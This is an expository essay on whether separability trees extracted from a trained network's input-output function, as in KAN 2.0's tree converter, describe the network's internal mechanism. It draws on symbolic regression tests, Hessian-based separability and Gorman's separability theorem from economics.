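# Whether a tree decomposition of a neural network's input-output function describes its internal mechanism

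## What is the difference between what a network computes and how it computes it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a set of examples. We can then ask how the trained network's outputs relate to its inputs, and whether that relation has any structure worth knowing. We can also ask what steps the network takes to get from input to output. This second question belongs to a research field called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can follow.

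A separability tree is a diagram with input variables at its leaves and branchings that show which groups of inputs affect the output only through a shared intermediate quantity. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a paper from MIT and Caltech on using neural networks in science, introduced a software tool, the tree converter, that draws such a tree for a trained network. The tree looks like a flow chart of a calculation that combines two inputs, combines two others, and then combines the results. To judge whether the network performs that calculation, we need to distinguish a function from an implementation of it.

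### Layers, activations and the input-output function

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers, with no loops. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes this as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), in which each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Each position in such a list is a unit, and the number it holds for a given input is its activation. The network computes an activation by multiplying the previous layer's numbers by weights, adding the results and a constant, and applying a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinearity, extra layers would not let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't, since a linear function of a linear function is linear.

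The last layer gives the output, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Each training example specifies what the output layer should produce for one input. As another textbook chapter, *Deep Feedforward Networks*, points out, the examples do not specify what the hidden layers should do, so the learning algorithm has to determine how to use them.

A network's input-output function maps every possible input to the network's output. It does not include hidden activations, so two networks with different numbers of layers, widths and weights compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. An implementation of that function is a particular network that computes it, with its own weights and intermediate activations.

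### One function, many implementations

Two short programs can multiply a pair of numbers in different ways. The first multiplies x by y and returns the result. The second computes x + y and x − y, squares both, subtracts the second square from the first and divides by four. Given 3 and 5, it computes 8 and −2, then 64 and 4, then 60, and returns 15. It returns the product for every pair because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, but it never multiplies x by y. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell which program is running.

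Both programs occur in trained networks. *KAN 2.0* works with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection where an ordinary network learns a single weight. After training on f(x, y) = xy, a KAN with only addition nodes had learned the sum-and-difference method, though according to the paper this was far from obvious from the network's diagram. A KAN with multiplication nodes learned to multiply directly.

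Those two networks had different building blocks, which might seem to explain the difference. The building blocks can also be identical. *Feedforward Neural Networks* treats the rule "if x then y, else z", where all three inputs are 0 or 1, and gives two networks for it, each with two hidden ReLU units, h₁ and h₂, and one output that a final function squeezes between 0 and 1. In the network with hand-picked weights, h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 1) is active only when x and y are both 1, and h₂ = ReLU(−x + z) only when x is 0 and z is 1. The output is close to 0 unless one of the two is active. Training produced other weights:

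- h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
- h₂ = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

Feeding four of the eight possible inputs through both networks gives these activations.

| Input (x, y, z) | Correct output | Hand-picked h₁, h₂ | Trained h₁, h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 5.21, 3.79 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.00, 0.40 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 2.47, 0.01 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 2.74, 0.00 |

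Both networks come within about one per cent of the right answer on every input, but the trained one works in nearly the opposite way. Its output is close to 1 when both hidden units are zero. h₁ lowers the output, and h₂ raises it again when x and y are both 1. The chapter adds that another training run can produce yet another, quite different set of weights.

These networks agree only approximately, so a very precise measurement of their outputs could still tell them apart. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that agree exactly. One is a recurrent network (one with loops) of four noisy units that compute parity, or whether a count is odd or even, and the other is a feedforward chain. Their input-output laws are identical at the delay at which they respond, but they differ in φ, a measure of how far a system's parts form an integrated whole. φ is 0.28 bits for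 the recurrent network and zero for the chain. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them, but a recording from one interior unit does so at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The construction also gives every recurrent network a feedforward counterpart that matches it at any chosen time horizon.

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms for it. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture.

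The best-known vocabulary for this distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in *Vision* (1982) that we must understand an information-processing device at three levels. He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds because addition is the operation that fits our expectations about paying for goods. The algorithmic level covers how the register adds, including how it represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as wheels or transistors. Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely, and that a task usually admits several algorithms even for a given representation.

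*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to neural networks and places units, circuits and patterns of activity at the implementation level. (Marr's use of "implementation" is narrower than the one above, since a particular network with its weights determines the algorithm as well as the parts.) Describing the middle level, the algorithm, requires translating activations into meaningful quantities, such as "the sum of x and y". Anyone who has the weights can list every multiplication the network performs, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this application of Marr's levels trivial, because without some interpretation of the activations, one can only point to the vectors as the representations and to the whole pass through the network as the algorithm.

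A mechanistic claim states which quantities a network computes internally, where it computes them, and how they cause the output. A behavioural summary describes only the input-output function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides interpretability research in the same way, into work that treats the model as a black box and work that examines its activations and parameters.

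### Three claims one could make with a tree

One of the functions on which *KAN 2.0* demonstrates its tree converter has four inputs:

f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²

The tree for f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)² has the output f at the top. Below it are two nodes, u = x₁² + x₂² and v = x₃² + x₄², which combine to give f = u² + v². The node for u branches into the leaves x₁ and x₂, and the node for v into x₃ and x₄. For the input (1, 2, 0, 3), u is 5, v is 9 and f is 25 + 81 = 106. The scalar that a node represents, its node quantity, is fixed only up to an invertible change of scale. For example, the square root of u would label the same node equally well, since either number determines the other.

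The paper describes training a KAN and a multilayer perceptron, the ordinary kind of feedforward network, on this function. When the networks were trained enough, the converter returned the correct tree for each. One could then make three claims about these networks, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim is that x₁ and x₂ affect f only through u, and x₃ and x₄ only through v. For example, changing (x₁, x₂) from (1, 2) to (2, 1) or (√5, 0) leaves the output the same, whatever x₃ and x₄ are. This is a fact about the two-column table, so it holds for every network that computes f, including one that adds up the six terms of the expanded polynomial and has no unit for u. For a trained network, which only approximates f, the claim holds approximately and over the range of inputs examined.

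A separability tree directly establishes only a claim about what the network computes, because the converter's tests use the network's outputs and its input gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input moves. *KAN 2.0* describes the network in this setting as an oracle whose weights and hidden activations are inaccessible. The gradients depend only on the function, even though software computes them by working backwards through the layers. If two networks agree at every point of a region, their gradients agree inside it too. Barez and colleagues note a similar limit in saliency maps, which use gradients to show the pixels that matter most to an image classifier but don't show how the model represents those inputs or uses them across its layers.

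A stronger claim is that the network represents the factors internally. In the example, this means that some pattern of activation in the hidden layers encodes u. The pattern stands for 5 when the first two inputs are (1, 2) and for 13 when they are (2, 3), regardless of the other two inputs. The usual evidence is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from a network's activations. However, a powerful enough probe can predict anything the activations contain information about. The input layer already contains everything needed to work out u, so a probe that can square and add will recover u there, before the network has done any computation. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence about the network unless the probe is limited, for instance to taking a weighted sum of activations.

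The strongest of the three claims is that the network uses the factors to produce its output. Suppose the network is processing (1, 2, 0, 3), and an experimenter replaces the internal pattern for u = 5 with the pattern for u = 13, leaving v unchanged. If the network computes f through that representation of u, the output must change from 106 to 13² + 9² = 250. If the output stays at 106, the network does not use that pattern to compute f, even if a probe can read u from it accurately.

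It is easy to build a network that represents a value without using it to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three integers i, j and k with three hidden units. The first unit holds i + j and the third holds k, as they would if the network added i and j first and then k. However, the output depends only on the second unit, which must therefore hold the whole sum. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, but that doesn't prove that the network adds in two steps.

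That network was constructed, but training can also leave such leftovers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. These networks carry a separate vector, called a token, through their layers for each patch of the image. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with activations from elsewhere no longer affected the prediction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, one of the principles Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose is to separate the information a network represents from the information it uses. They cite a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise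 it.

The counting networks also showed the reverse pattern in their middle layers, where swapping object tokens flipped predictions even though probes recovered little information about the count. So a causal effect at some location does not by itself show which quantity produces it. In the four-variable example, hidden units would count as carrying u only if overwriting them changed the output to 250, and to the corresponding value for every other substitution of u.

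## How is a separability tree obtained from a trained network?

The tests behind the tree converter come from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of inputs and outputs. The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their length, so trying them one by one soon takes too long. The search is far easier if the unknown function splits into parts with fewer inputs each, and researchers developed the tests to detect such splits.

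### A network that fills the gaps in a table

Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, trained a neural network on a table of measurements and used its predictions to test whether the function could be simplified. For example, if an output depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference, adding the same amount to both inputs leaves it unchanged. Checking this from the measurements alone requires a second data point with exactly the same difference, which a table rarely contains, so they used the network's predictions wherever they had no data. If shifting both inputs changed the prediction by less than seven times the network's typical error, their program replaced the two inputs with their difference and started again on the smaller problem. It tested sums, products and ratios in the same way.

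To test whether a function is a sum g(x₁) + h(x₂), the program compared four predictions at the corners of a rectangle. For any such sum,

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) + f(c₁, x₂) − f(c₁, c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants, so three corners determine the fourth. For a product, multiplication and division take the place of addition and subtraction. The program accepted a split if the average mismatch was less than ten times the network's error, and then ran again on each part.

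The program combined these steps to recover Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies in terms of nine inputs: a constant, two masses and six coordinates. It first used the physical units to reduce the inputs to six dimensionless ratios. It then found from the network's predictions that two pairs of coordinates matter only through their differences, and that the ratio of the masses contributes a separate factor. Finally, it fitted polynomials to the remaining pieces to complete the formula. The program recovered all 100 formulas that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Earlier public software had recovered 71 of them.

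This version could detect only four ways for a pair of inputs to combine. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) removed that limit by using the gradients of the fitted network, which can show that a group of inputs affects the output only through a single quantity, whatever its form. In a test on the relativistic sum of four velocities, the program found that v₁ and v₂ affect the result only through (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂), in units where the speed of light is 1, and replaced them with that quantity. It then combined the new quantity with v₃ in the same way, which left a function of two inputs that it could find by trial and error. Of twelve new formulas with this kind of structure, the older program solved five and the new one solved all twelve.

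Udrescu and colleagues describe their method as reverse-engineering the computational graph of an unknown function. They mean the graph of a formula, in which each node holds an operation such as +, × or sin. The neural network they fit also has a computational graph, which consists of its units and weights, but they know that graph before they start. It has four hidden layers of 128, 128, 64 and 64 units whatever the formula is. The program takes values and gradients from the network and never searches its layers for parts of the formula.

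Even the formula's graph is partly a matter of choice. One test function was written as a sum of four products, three of them containing square roots. The program returned cos(arccos x + arccos y + arccos z), which has a quite different graph. This counted as a solution because the two expressions agree for all inputs between −1 and 1.

### Four tests on derivatives

*KAN 2.0* takes its tests largely from this work but replaces the rectangle with second derivatives. In the running example, f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², the slope along x₁ is ∂f/∂x₁ = 4x₁(x₁² + x₂²). This expression does not contain x₃, so the cross-derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₃ is zero. For any sum of functions of non-overlapping groups, the cross-derivative for two inputs from different groups is zero, because differentiating by an input from one group removes the other group's function. The Hessian, the table of all second derivatives,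 is therefore zero here outside two blocks, one for x₁ and x₂ and one for x₃ and x₄.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 12x₁² + 4x₂² | 8x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 8x₁x₂ | 4x₁² + 12x₂² | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 12x₃² + 4x₄² | 8x₃x₄ |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 8x₃x₄ | 4x₃² + 12x₄² |

f is additively separable into a function of x₁ and x₂ and a function of x₃ and x₄ because the entries outside the blocks are zero. Integrating the cross-derivative over a rectangle gives the mismatch between its four corners. If the cross-derivative is zero throughout a box-shaped region, no rectangle in it has a mismatch, so the function is additively separable there.

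The Hessian at a single point can miss an interaction. At (1, 2, 0, 3), the cross-derivative of x₃ and x₄ is 8 × 0 × 3 = 0, although these two inputs interact. The converter's code, reproduced in a walkthrough on the programming site CSDN, therefore computes the Hessian at many sample points, rescales each entry by the spread of the two inputs, and takes the entry's median size across the points. *Interprebility 5*, a tutorial for the authors' software package pykan, applies this method to x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ at 100 random points. The entries for the three interacting pairs are between 0.31 and 0.37 and all others are zero, so the software reports three groups.

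For products, the converter takes a logarithm first. Since log|gh| = log|g| + log|h|, a multiplicatively separable function has the same zero blocks in the Hessian of log|f|. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, use an equivalent condition that avoids the logarithm:

f × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂f/∂xᵢ × ∂f/∂xⱼ

In the running example, with i = 1 and j = 3, the left side is zero and the right side is 16x₁x₃(x₁² + x₂²)(x₃² + x₄²), so f is not a product of its two groups. Even adding a constant to a product breaks the condition. For 1 + x₁x₂, the two sides differ by 1 everywhere.

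Generalized separability covers cases like 1 + x₁x₂, where an outer function hides a sum or product. The function has the form F(g + h), with g and h depending on different groups. By the chain rule, its slope is F′ × ∂g/∂xᵢ along an input in the first group and F′ × ∂h/∂xⱼ along an input in the second. Dividing one slope by the other cancels F′:

(∂f/∂xᵢ)/(∂f/∂xⱼ) = (∂g/∂xᵢ)/(∂h/∂xⱼ)

The right side is a function of the first group times a function of the second, so the converter applies the multiplicative test to this ratio. For 1 + x₁x₂ the ratio is x₂/x₁, which passes. *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ratio cannot distinguish inner addition from inner multiplication. Any product of positive quantities is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, and F can absorb the exponential.

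The test for generalized symmetry requires less of the function. A group of inputs must affect the output through one scalar, but the function may combine that scalar with the other inputs in any way. Suppose f = g(h(x₁, x₂), x₃, x₄). The slopes along x₁ and x₂ are then (∂g/∂h)(∂h/∂x₁) and (∂g/∂h)(∂h/∂x₂). The common factor ∂g/∂h may depend on every input, but it changes only the length of the gradient in the x₁–x₂ plane, or reverses it. The line along which the gradient points depends on x₁ and x₂ alone. In the running example,

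(∂f/∂x₁)/(∂f/∂x₂) = 4x₁(x₁² + x₂²) / (4x₂(x₁² + x₂²)) = x₁/x₂

whatever x₃ and x₄ are. The pair x₁ and x₃ fails the same test. Its ratio is x₁(x₁² + x₂²) / (x₃(x₃² + x₄²)), and with x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 3 it equals 1/2 when x₂ is 2 but 1/10 when x₂ is 0.

If we hold x₃ and x₄ fixed, we can draw the contour lines of f in the x₁–x₂ plane, and the gradient is always at right angles to them. When the gradient's direction at each point is the same for every choice of x₃ and x₄, the contours are also the same. Here they are circles around the origin, and x₃ and x₄ affect only the value of f on each circle. The node quantity can be any quantity that is constant on each circle and differs from one circle to another.

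The test can therefore show that a node quantity exists without giving a formula for it, so Udrescu and colleagues run it before the slow search for one. To measure how steady the gradient's direction is, they keep a group's inputs fixed, fill in the other inputs from other rows of the data, and compute how closely the gradients line up. The pykan software can also check a proposed formula by comparing its gradient with the network's. In the *Interprebility 5* tutorial, which uses the function a√(1 + (b/c)²), the two gradients align closely at all of the sample points when the proposed formula is b/c, but at only 20 per cent of them when it is bc.

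Deng and colleagues describe such conditions as signatures for screening candidates. A function with the structure must satisfy them, but satisfying them does not always fully prove that a function has the structure. For instance, the gradient test cannot be applied where the gradient is zero.

### From the tests to a tree

Generalized separability, the form F(g + h), includes additive separability, where F is the identity, and multiplicative separability, where F is an exponential. Any function of this form also has generalized symmetry, because each group of variables affects the output only through g or h. But a function can have generalized symmetry without generalized separability. For example, ux₃ + x₃², where u = x₁² + x₂², has generalized symmetry in x₁ and x₂, but the ratio of its slopes along x₁ and x₃ is 2x₁x₃/(u + 2x₃), which does not factor into a part for x₁ and x₂ and a part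 for x₃. The converter therefore uses the symmetry test to decide where the tree branches, and the stricter tests to label the branchings.

The code that CSDN reproduces builds the tree upwards from the leaves. For the running example, it starts with x₁ and adds x₂, since the pair passes the symmetry test. Adding x₃ fails because the slope along x₃ relative to the other two depends on x₄, and adding x₄ fails because its relative slope depends on x₃. The code then closes the group {x₁, x₂} and forms a second group from x₃ and x₄. In the next round, it treats each group as a single item and joins the two at the output.

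*KAN 2.0* illustrates a deeper hierarchy with a function of eight inputs:

((x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²)² + ((x₅² + x₆²)² + (x₇² + x₈²)²)²

Here the converter groups the inputs into four pairs, combines the pairs into two groups of four, and joins those at the root.

After the branches are in place, the code labels them. It tests the root for addition, multiplication and generalized separability, but tests lower branchings only for generalized separability. This makes sense because the quantity at a lower node can be rescaled. For example, the node for u could hold x₁² + x₂², which is a sum, or exp(x₁² + x₂²), which is the product of exp(x₁²) and exp(x₂²), and the output is compatible with either. Only the output has a fixed scale, so the tests can distinguish a sum from a product only at the root.

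### The trees of networks in training

*KAN 2.0* first applies the converter to exact formulas. The converter returns the right trees, which confirms that its tests work with perfect derivatives. The paper then applies the converter repeatedly to a KAN and a multilayer perceptron during training. On the four-variable running example, it reports that both networks gradually acquired structure until they reached the correct tree, passing through different intermediate trees.

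The other example was f = sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²). Its correct tree has a product at the root, with x₁ on one side and a node for x₂ and x₃ on the other. Early in training, both networks produced a tree with more structure than the function has, in which all three inputs contributed separate factors, as if the function were a(x₁)b(x₂)c(x₃). As the networks fitted the data better, both lost the extra separation and arrived at the correct tree. The KAN went through an intermediate structure that did not appear in the perceptron.

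The derivatives suggest that the network had to learn the interaction between x₂ and x₃, whose entry in the Hessian of log|f| is 2x₂x₃/(x₂² + x₃²)². A network that has learned only the broad shape of the function can miss this interaction, and the multiplicative test will then separate x₂ from x₃. The early tree may correctly describe the function that the half-trained network computes, which is not yet the target function.

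Since the tests depend only on the function, two networks that have learned the same function should have the same tree. The agreement between their trees is evidence that the tests work despite the small errors of real networks, at least for two formulas with known answers, which have three and four inputs.

### Seeds, thresholds and derivatives

*KAN 2.0* warns that the results can depend on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, and on the thresholds. Thresholds are needed because a trained network's cross-derivatives are rarely exactly zero, so someone has to decide which values are small enough to count as zero. In the code on CSDN, the function that draws the tree uses default thresholds of 0.001 for symmetry and 0.1 for separability. Udrescu and Tegmark had tied their thresholds to the fitted network's error, so a poor fit led to a more lenient test. The defaults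 in the CSDN code stay the same regardless of how well the network fits.

The paper's other warning concerns second derivatives. Training compares a network's outputs with the correct outputs, and does not check how the slopes change between data points. The authors give an adversarial example:

f_ε(x) = f(x) + ε sin(x/ε)

The added ripple is never larger than ε in magnitude, so f_ε approaches f as ε shrinks. But the ripple's second derivative is −(1/ε) sin(x/ε), whose amplitude grows without limit. With ε = 0.001, the output changes by at most 0.001, while the second derivative changes by up to 1,000.

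A ripple disrupts a separability test only if it involves inputs from both groups. Suppose a network computes the running example plus 0.001 × sin(1000(x₁ + x₃)). It would look almost perfect on ordinary test data, but its cross-derivative for x₁ and x₃ would swing between −1,000 and 1,000, and the converter would find no separation between them. The test for generalized separability is even more sensitive to such ripples, because it takes second derivatives of a ratio of slopes and so involves third derivatives of f.

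Udrescu and colleagues warn against using ReLU activations with derivative-based tests. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and every such network would pass the Hessian test for additive separability.

*KAN 2.0* considers its rippled function unlikely to arise in practice, but less extreme errors are a practical problem. Ibata and colleagues report that standard networks are generally too inaccurate for separability tests and lead to both false positives and false negatives. They say a relative error of about 10 per cent in the Hessian is enough to make the test for zero cross-derivatives unreliable. They designed a network that fits functions much more closely and whose derivatives have exact formulas. Its mixed second derivatives were more accurate than those of standard perceptrons by a median factor of about 1,200, and more accurate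 than those of perceptrons given a further round of optimisation by a median factor of 370. Using this network, their program recovered all 120 formulas in the noiseless AI Feynman benchmark.

A physicist wants the structure of the law that produced the data, and these inaccuracies, such as a spurious ripple, obscure it. But someone studying the network needs to account for the ripple because it is part of the function the network computes. A tree that leaves it out may therefore describe the law better but the network less accurately.

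### Later versions of the tests

Recent work has extended the tests to detect more kinds of split. Deng and colleagues allow the parts of a function to share inputs. For example, no pair of inputs in f = x₁x₂ + x₃ sin x₂ passes the symmetry test, so the tree converter would attach all three leaves to one node. The extended test detects that f is a sum of one part without x₃ and another without x₁. The resulting diagram is not strictly a tree, because x₂ feeds into two branches. Ibata and colleagues also allow overlapping splits and add tests for particular node quantities, such as a distance from the origin or a product of powers.

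Some of this work separates the tests from any particular network. In their idealised experiments, Deng and colleagues calculate the derivatives directly from the true formulas, without a network. *KAN-SR* (2025) uses a small network only to interpolate the data. It applies the original AI Feynman tests to this network, splits the problem into parts, and then trains KANs on those parts. The KANs that lead to the final formula are therefore separate from the network used to find the splits.

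### Functional and anatomical modularity

*KAN 2.0* calls the structure its trees display functional modularity, since it concerns the overall function a network represents. Anatomical modularity concerns the wiring, and is the tendency of nearby units to have stronger connections than distant ones. Artificial units have no physical location, so *KAN 2.0* assigns them positions and swaps them to shorten the connections. The overall structure of one perceptron was still unclear after this procedure, even though its task was hierarchical.

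Looking for anatomical modularity requires examining the weights. For the tree converter, the paper instead treats the network as an oracle because its internal details are "too complicated to analyze". The converter accepts any Python function, and every example in the *Interprebility 5* tutorial is a one-line formula rather than a network. One of them is the eight-variable function above. The software draws a tree for it, although it has no hidden layers for the tree to describe.

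The trees can also be used in a way that does not depend on the first network's internal structure. To find the formula f = qvB/m, a large KAN is trained on the data and its tree is extracted, which shows that the four inputs contribute separate factors. A second KAN is then built with this separation and trained to obtain the formula. The second network keeps the inputs apart because the connections between its modules were removed, whether or not the first network also kept them apart.

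## Does a function have only one tree?

The converter's tests describe a function rather than a network, but a function could still have several trees. Economists had already studied this problem to learn when they could sort the goods a consumer buys into groups, such as food and clothing, and summarise each group with one number. Their results imply that the branching is unique if every input affects the output and the inputs can vary independently, provided that nodes may have more than two branches. The quantities at the nodes are not unique, and the whole tree depends on which inputs we choose and the ranges over which they vary.

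### Separable groups of goods

A utility function gives each bundle of goods a number, with higher numbers for bundles the consumer prefers. A group of goods is separable if the consumer's ranking of bundles within it never depends on the goods outside it. The utility function then has the form U(f(group), other goods), where U increases with f. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, describes a commuter who chooses between a car and a bicycle. With ten gallons of petrol she prefers the car, but with no petrol she would presumably prefer the bicycle. Cars and bicycles are therefore not a separable group, because no score f calculated from them alone can rank them both ways.

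Bergstrom's proof also shows how to construct a group's score, which is the utility with the other goods held at any fixed values. In the running example, f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², holding x₃ and x₄ at 0 gives (x₁² + x₂²)² as a node quantity for x₁ and x₂. Holding them at 0 and 3 gives the same expression plus 81, which works equally well.

For smooth functions there is a test that uses slopes. According to Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, the economist Sono published the idea of separability in Japanese in 1943, and it became widely known only after a translation appeared in 1961. Leontief (1947), in *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*, developed it independently. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, write the condition as

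∂/∂xₖ [ (∂U/∂xᵢ)/(∂U/∂xⱼ) ] = 0

for every i and j in the group and every k outside it. The ratio in brackets is the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of good j that makes up for losing a little of good i. This Leontief-Sono condition is in substance the tree converter's symmetry test, since the ratios of the slopes fix the line along which the gradient points.

The economists' definition is stricter in one respect. In x₃(x₁ + x₂), the slopes along x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the pair passes the converter's test. But raising x₁ increases the output when x₃ is positive and decreases it when x₃ is negative. If x₃ can take both signs, the ranking can reverse, so the pair is not separable in the economists' sense.

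### Overlapping groups

In x₁ + x₂ + x₃, every pair of inputs passes the symmetry test, so we can draw three trees with two branches at each node, one for each pair we could combine first. A sum of ten inputs has 34,459,425 such trees. They all describe the function correctly, and its outputs give no reason to prefer one over another.

To save time, the AI Feynman program of Udrescu and colleagues compares the possible decompositions at each step and pursues only the most accurate one. For a sum of three inputs, the choice would be arbitrary, because small errors in the fitted network would determine which two inputs the program grouped first.

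The remedy is to draw one node with three branches. A theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 shows when this is justified. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, defines two groups as overlapping if they share an input and neither contains the other. Gorman's theorem states that if two overlapping groups are separable, so are:

- their union
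- their intersection
- the part of each group that lies outside the other
- the set of inputs that belong to exactly one of them.

If {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} are separable, for example, {x₁, x₃} must be separable too.

Overlap also restricts how the inputs can combine. Suppose we can compute a function of three inputs by combining either x₁ and x₂ first or x₂ and x₃ first. Fishburn and Wakker note that nineteenth-century mathematicians showed that, under certain regularity conditions, such a function has the form F(p(x₁) + q(x₂) + r(x₃)).

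We can see why by writing f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the three slopes. The first pair passes the test, so f₁/f₂ is some function A(x₁, x₂). The second pair passes, so f₂/f₃ is some function B(x₂, x₃). It follows that f₂ = B f₃ and f₁ = AB f₃. The order in which we take second derivatives makes no difference, so the slope of f₁ along x₂ equals the slope of f₂ along x₁. Substituting the two expressions and cancelling leaves

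f₃ × ∂(AB)/∂x₂ = 0

If f₃ is not zero, AB = f₁/f₃ does not depend on x₂, so the pair {x₁, x₃} passes as well. A must also be a function of x₁ divided by a function of x₂, and B a function of x₂ divided by a function of x₃. The three slopes are therefore in the ratio p′(x₁) : q′(x₂) : r′(x₃), and f depends only on the sum p + q + r.

This argument needs at least three inputs or groups. With two, the function may combine them in a way that no rescaling can turn into a sum. Bergstrom's example is U = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², for which U(1, 1) = U(3, 0) = 3 and U(3, 2) = U(8, 1) = 17. If U were a rescaled sum, these equalities would imply U(1, 2) = U(8, 0), but the values are 7 and 8.

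A node with three or more branches can therefore be one of two kinds. Any pair of branches can form a group in x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but no pair can in x₁x₂ + x₃ sin x₂, the earlier example of a function whose parts share an input. If the diagram marks each node's kind, one tree records every separable group. Any two groups that partly overlap come from the same sum-like node, and all the others are either nested or disjoint, so they fit into a tree. *Decomposition of multiattribute expected-utility functions* (1988) calls such a diagram a composition tree and uses it for a closely related kind of separability.

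### What the theorem assumes

Gorman's theorem fails if the function does not depend on one of its inputs. Take f = x₁x₄ + x₃, where x₂ is also an input but has no effect. The pairs {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} both pass the symmetry test because the slope along x₂ is always zero. Their union does not pass, since the slope along x₁ divided by the slope along x₃ is x₄, which is outside the union. An irrelevant input can be attached to any branch, so we should remove such inputs before drawing the tree.

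An input can also matter in general but have no effect at particular values of the other inputs. In x₁x₂x₃, for instance, x₁ and x₂ have no effect when x₃ is 0. *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities* shows that if inputs can lose their effect in this way, the theorem's result for unions still holds but its result for differences does not. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives counterexamples to the theorem for groups that are separable only in a weaker, non-strict sense.

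Gorman also made technical assumptions about the set of possible inputs, including that a continuous path joins any two points in it. Sertel (1971), in *Order, Topology and Preference*, argued that the set only needs to be connected. These assumptions cause no difficulty for a network whose inputs are numbers that range freely over intervals.

### Functions of zeros and ones

Some functions have only 0 and 1 as inputs and outputs, so they have no slopes to compare. The computer scientist Robert Ashenhurst studied how to split such functions in the 1950s, when engineers wanted to build switching circuits from smaller parts. A disjoint decomposition has the form f = F(φ(Y), Z), where Y and Z are non-overlapping groups of inputs and φ outputs a single 0 or 1.

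To test a group Y, we write the function as a table with a column for each setting of Y and a row for each setting of Z. The decomposition exists exactly when the table has no more than two different columns, because φ can only tell F which of two columns to use. Here is the table for the earlier rule "if x then y, else z", with x and y as the group:

| | x=0, y=0 | x=0, y=1 | x=1, y=0 | x=1, y=1 |
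|---|---|---|---|---|
| z=0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z=1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There are three different columns, so x and y do not form a group. The other two pairs do not form groups either, so the tree for this rule is a single node with three leaves.

One task in *KAN 2.0* has more structure. It takes nine inputs in three groups of three, finds the majority within each group, and then takes the majority of the three results. The table for one group has eight columns, but only two are distinct, since only the group's majority matters. The tree therefore has three nodes with three leaves each, joined at the root. No pair within a group passes, because a pair can contain zero, one or two 1s, which give three different columns.

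Groups can overlap here too. Any pair of inputs qualifies as a group in "x and y and z", in "x or y or z", and in the parity of three inputs. As with sums, one three-way node replaces the competing trees.

Each node quantity φ in these trees takes only two values, so the only other way to label them is to swap 0 and 1.

### The scale of a node quantity

A continuous node quantity can be relabeled in infinitely many ways. Tyson shows in *Preference symmetries, partial differential equations, and functional forms for utility* that, over a box-shaped region, two smooth functions whose slopes are all positive have gradients in the same direction everywhere exactly when one is an increasing function of the other. The symmetry test depends only on the direction of the gradient, so it cannot distinguish a quantity h from h³ or exp(h). If h is always positive, h² and log h work equally well, but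 h² fails when h takes both signs because it gives 3 and −3 the same value.

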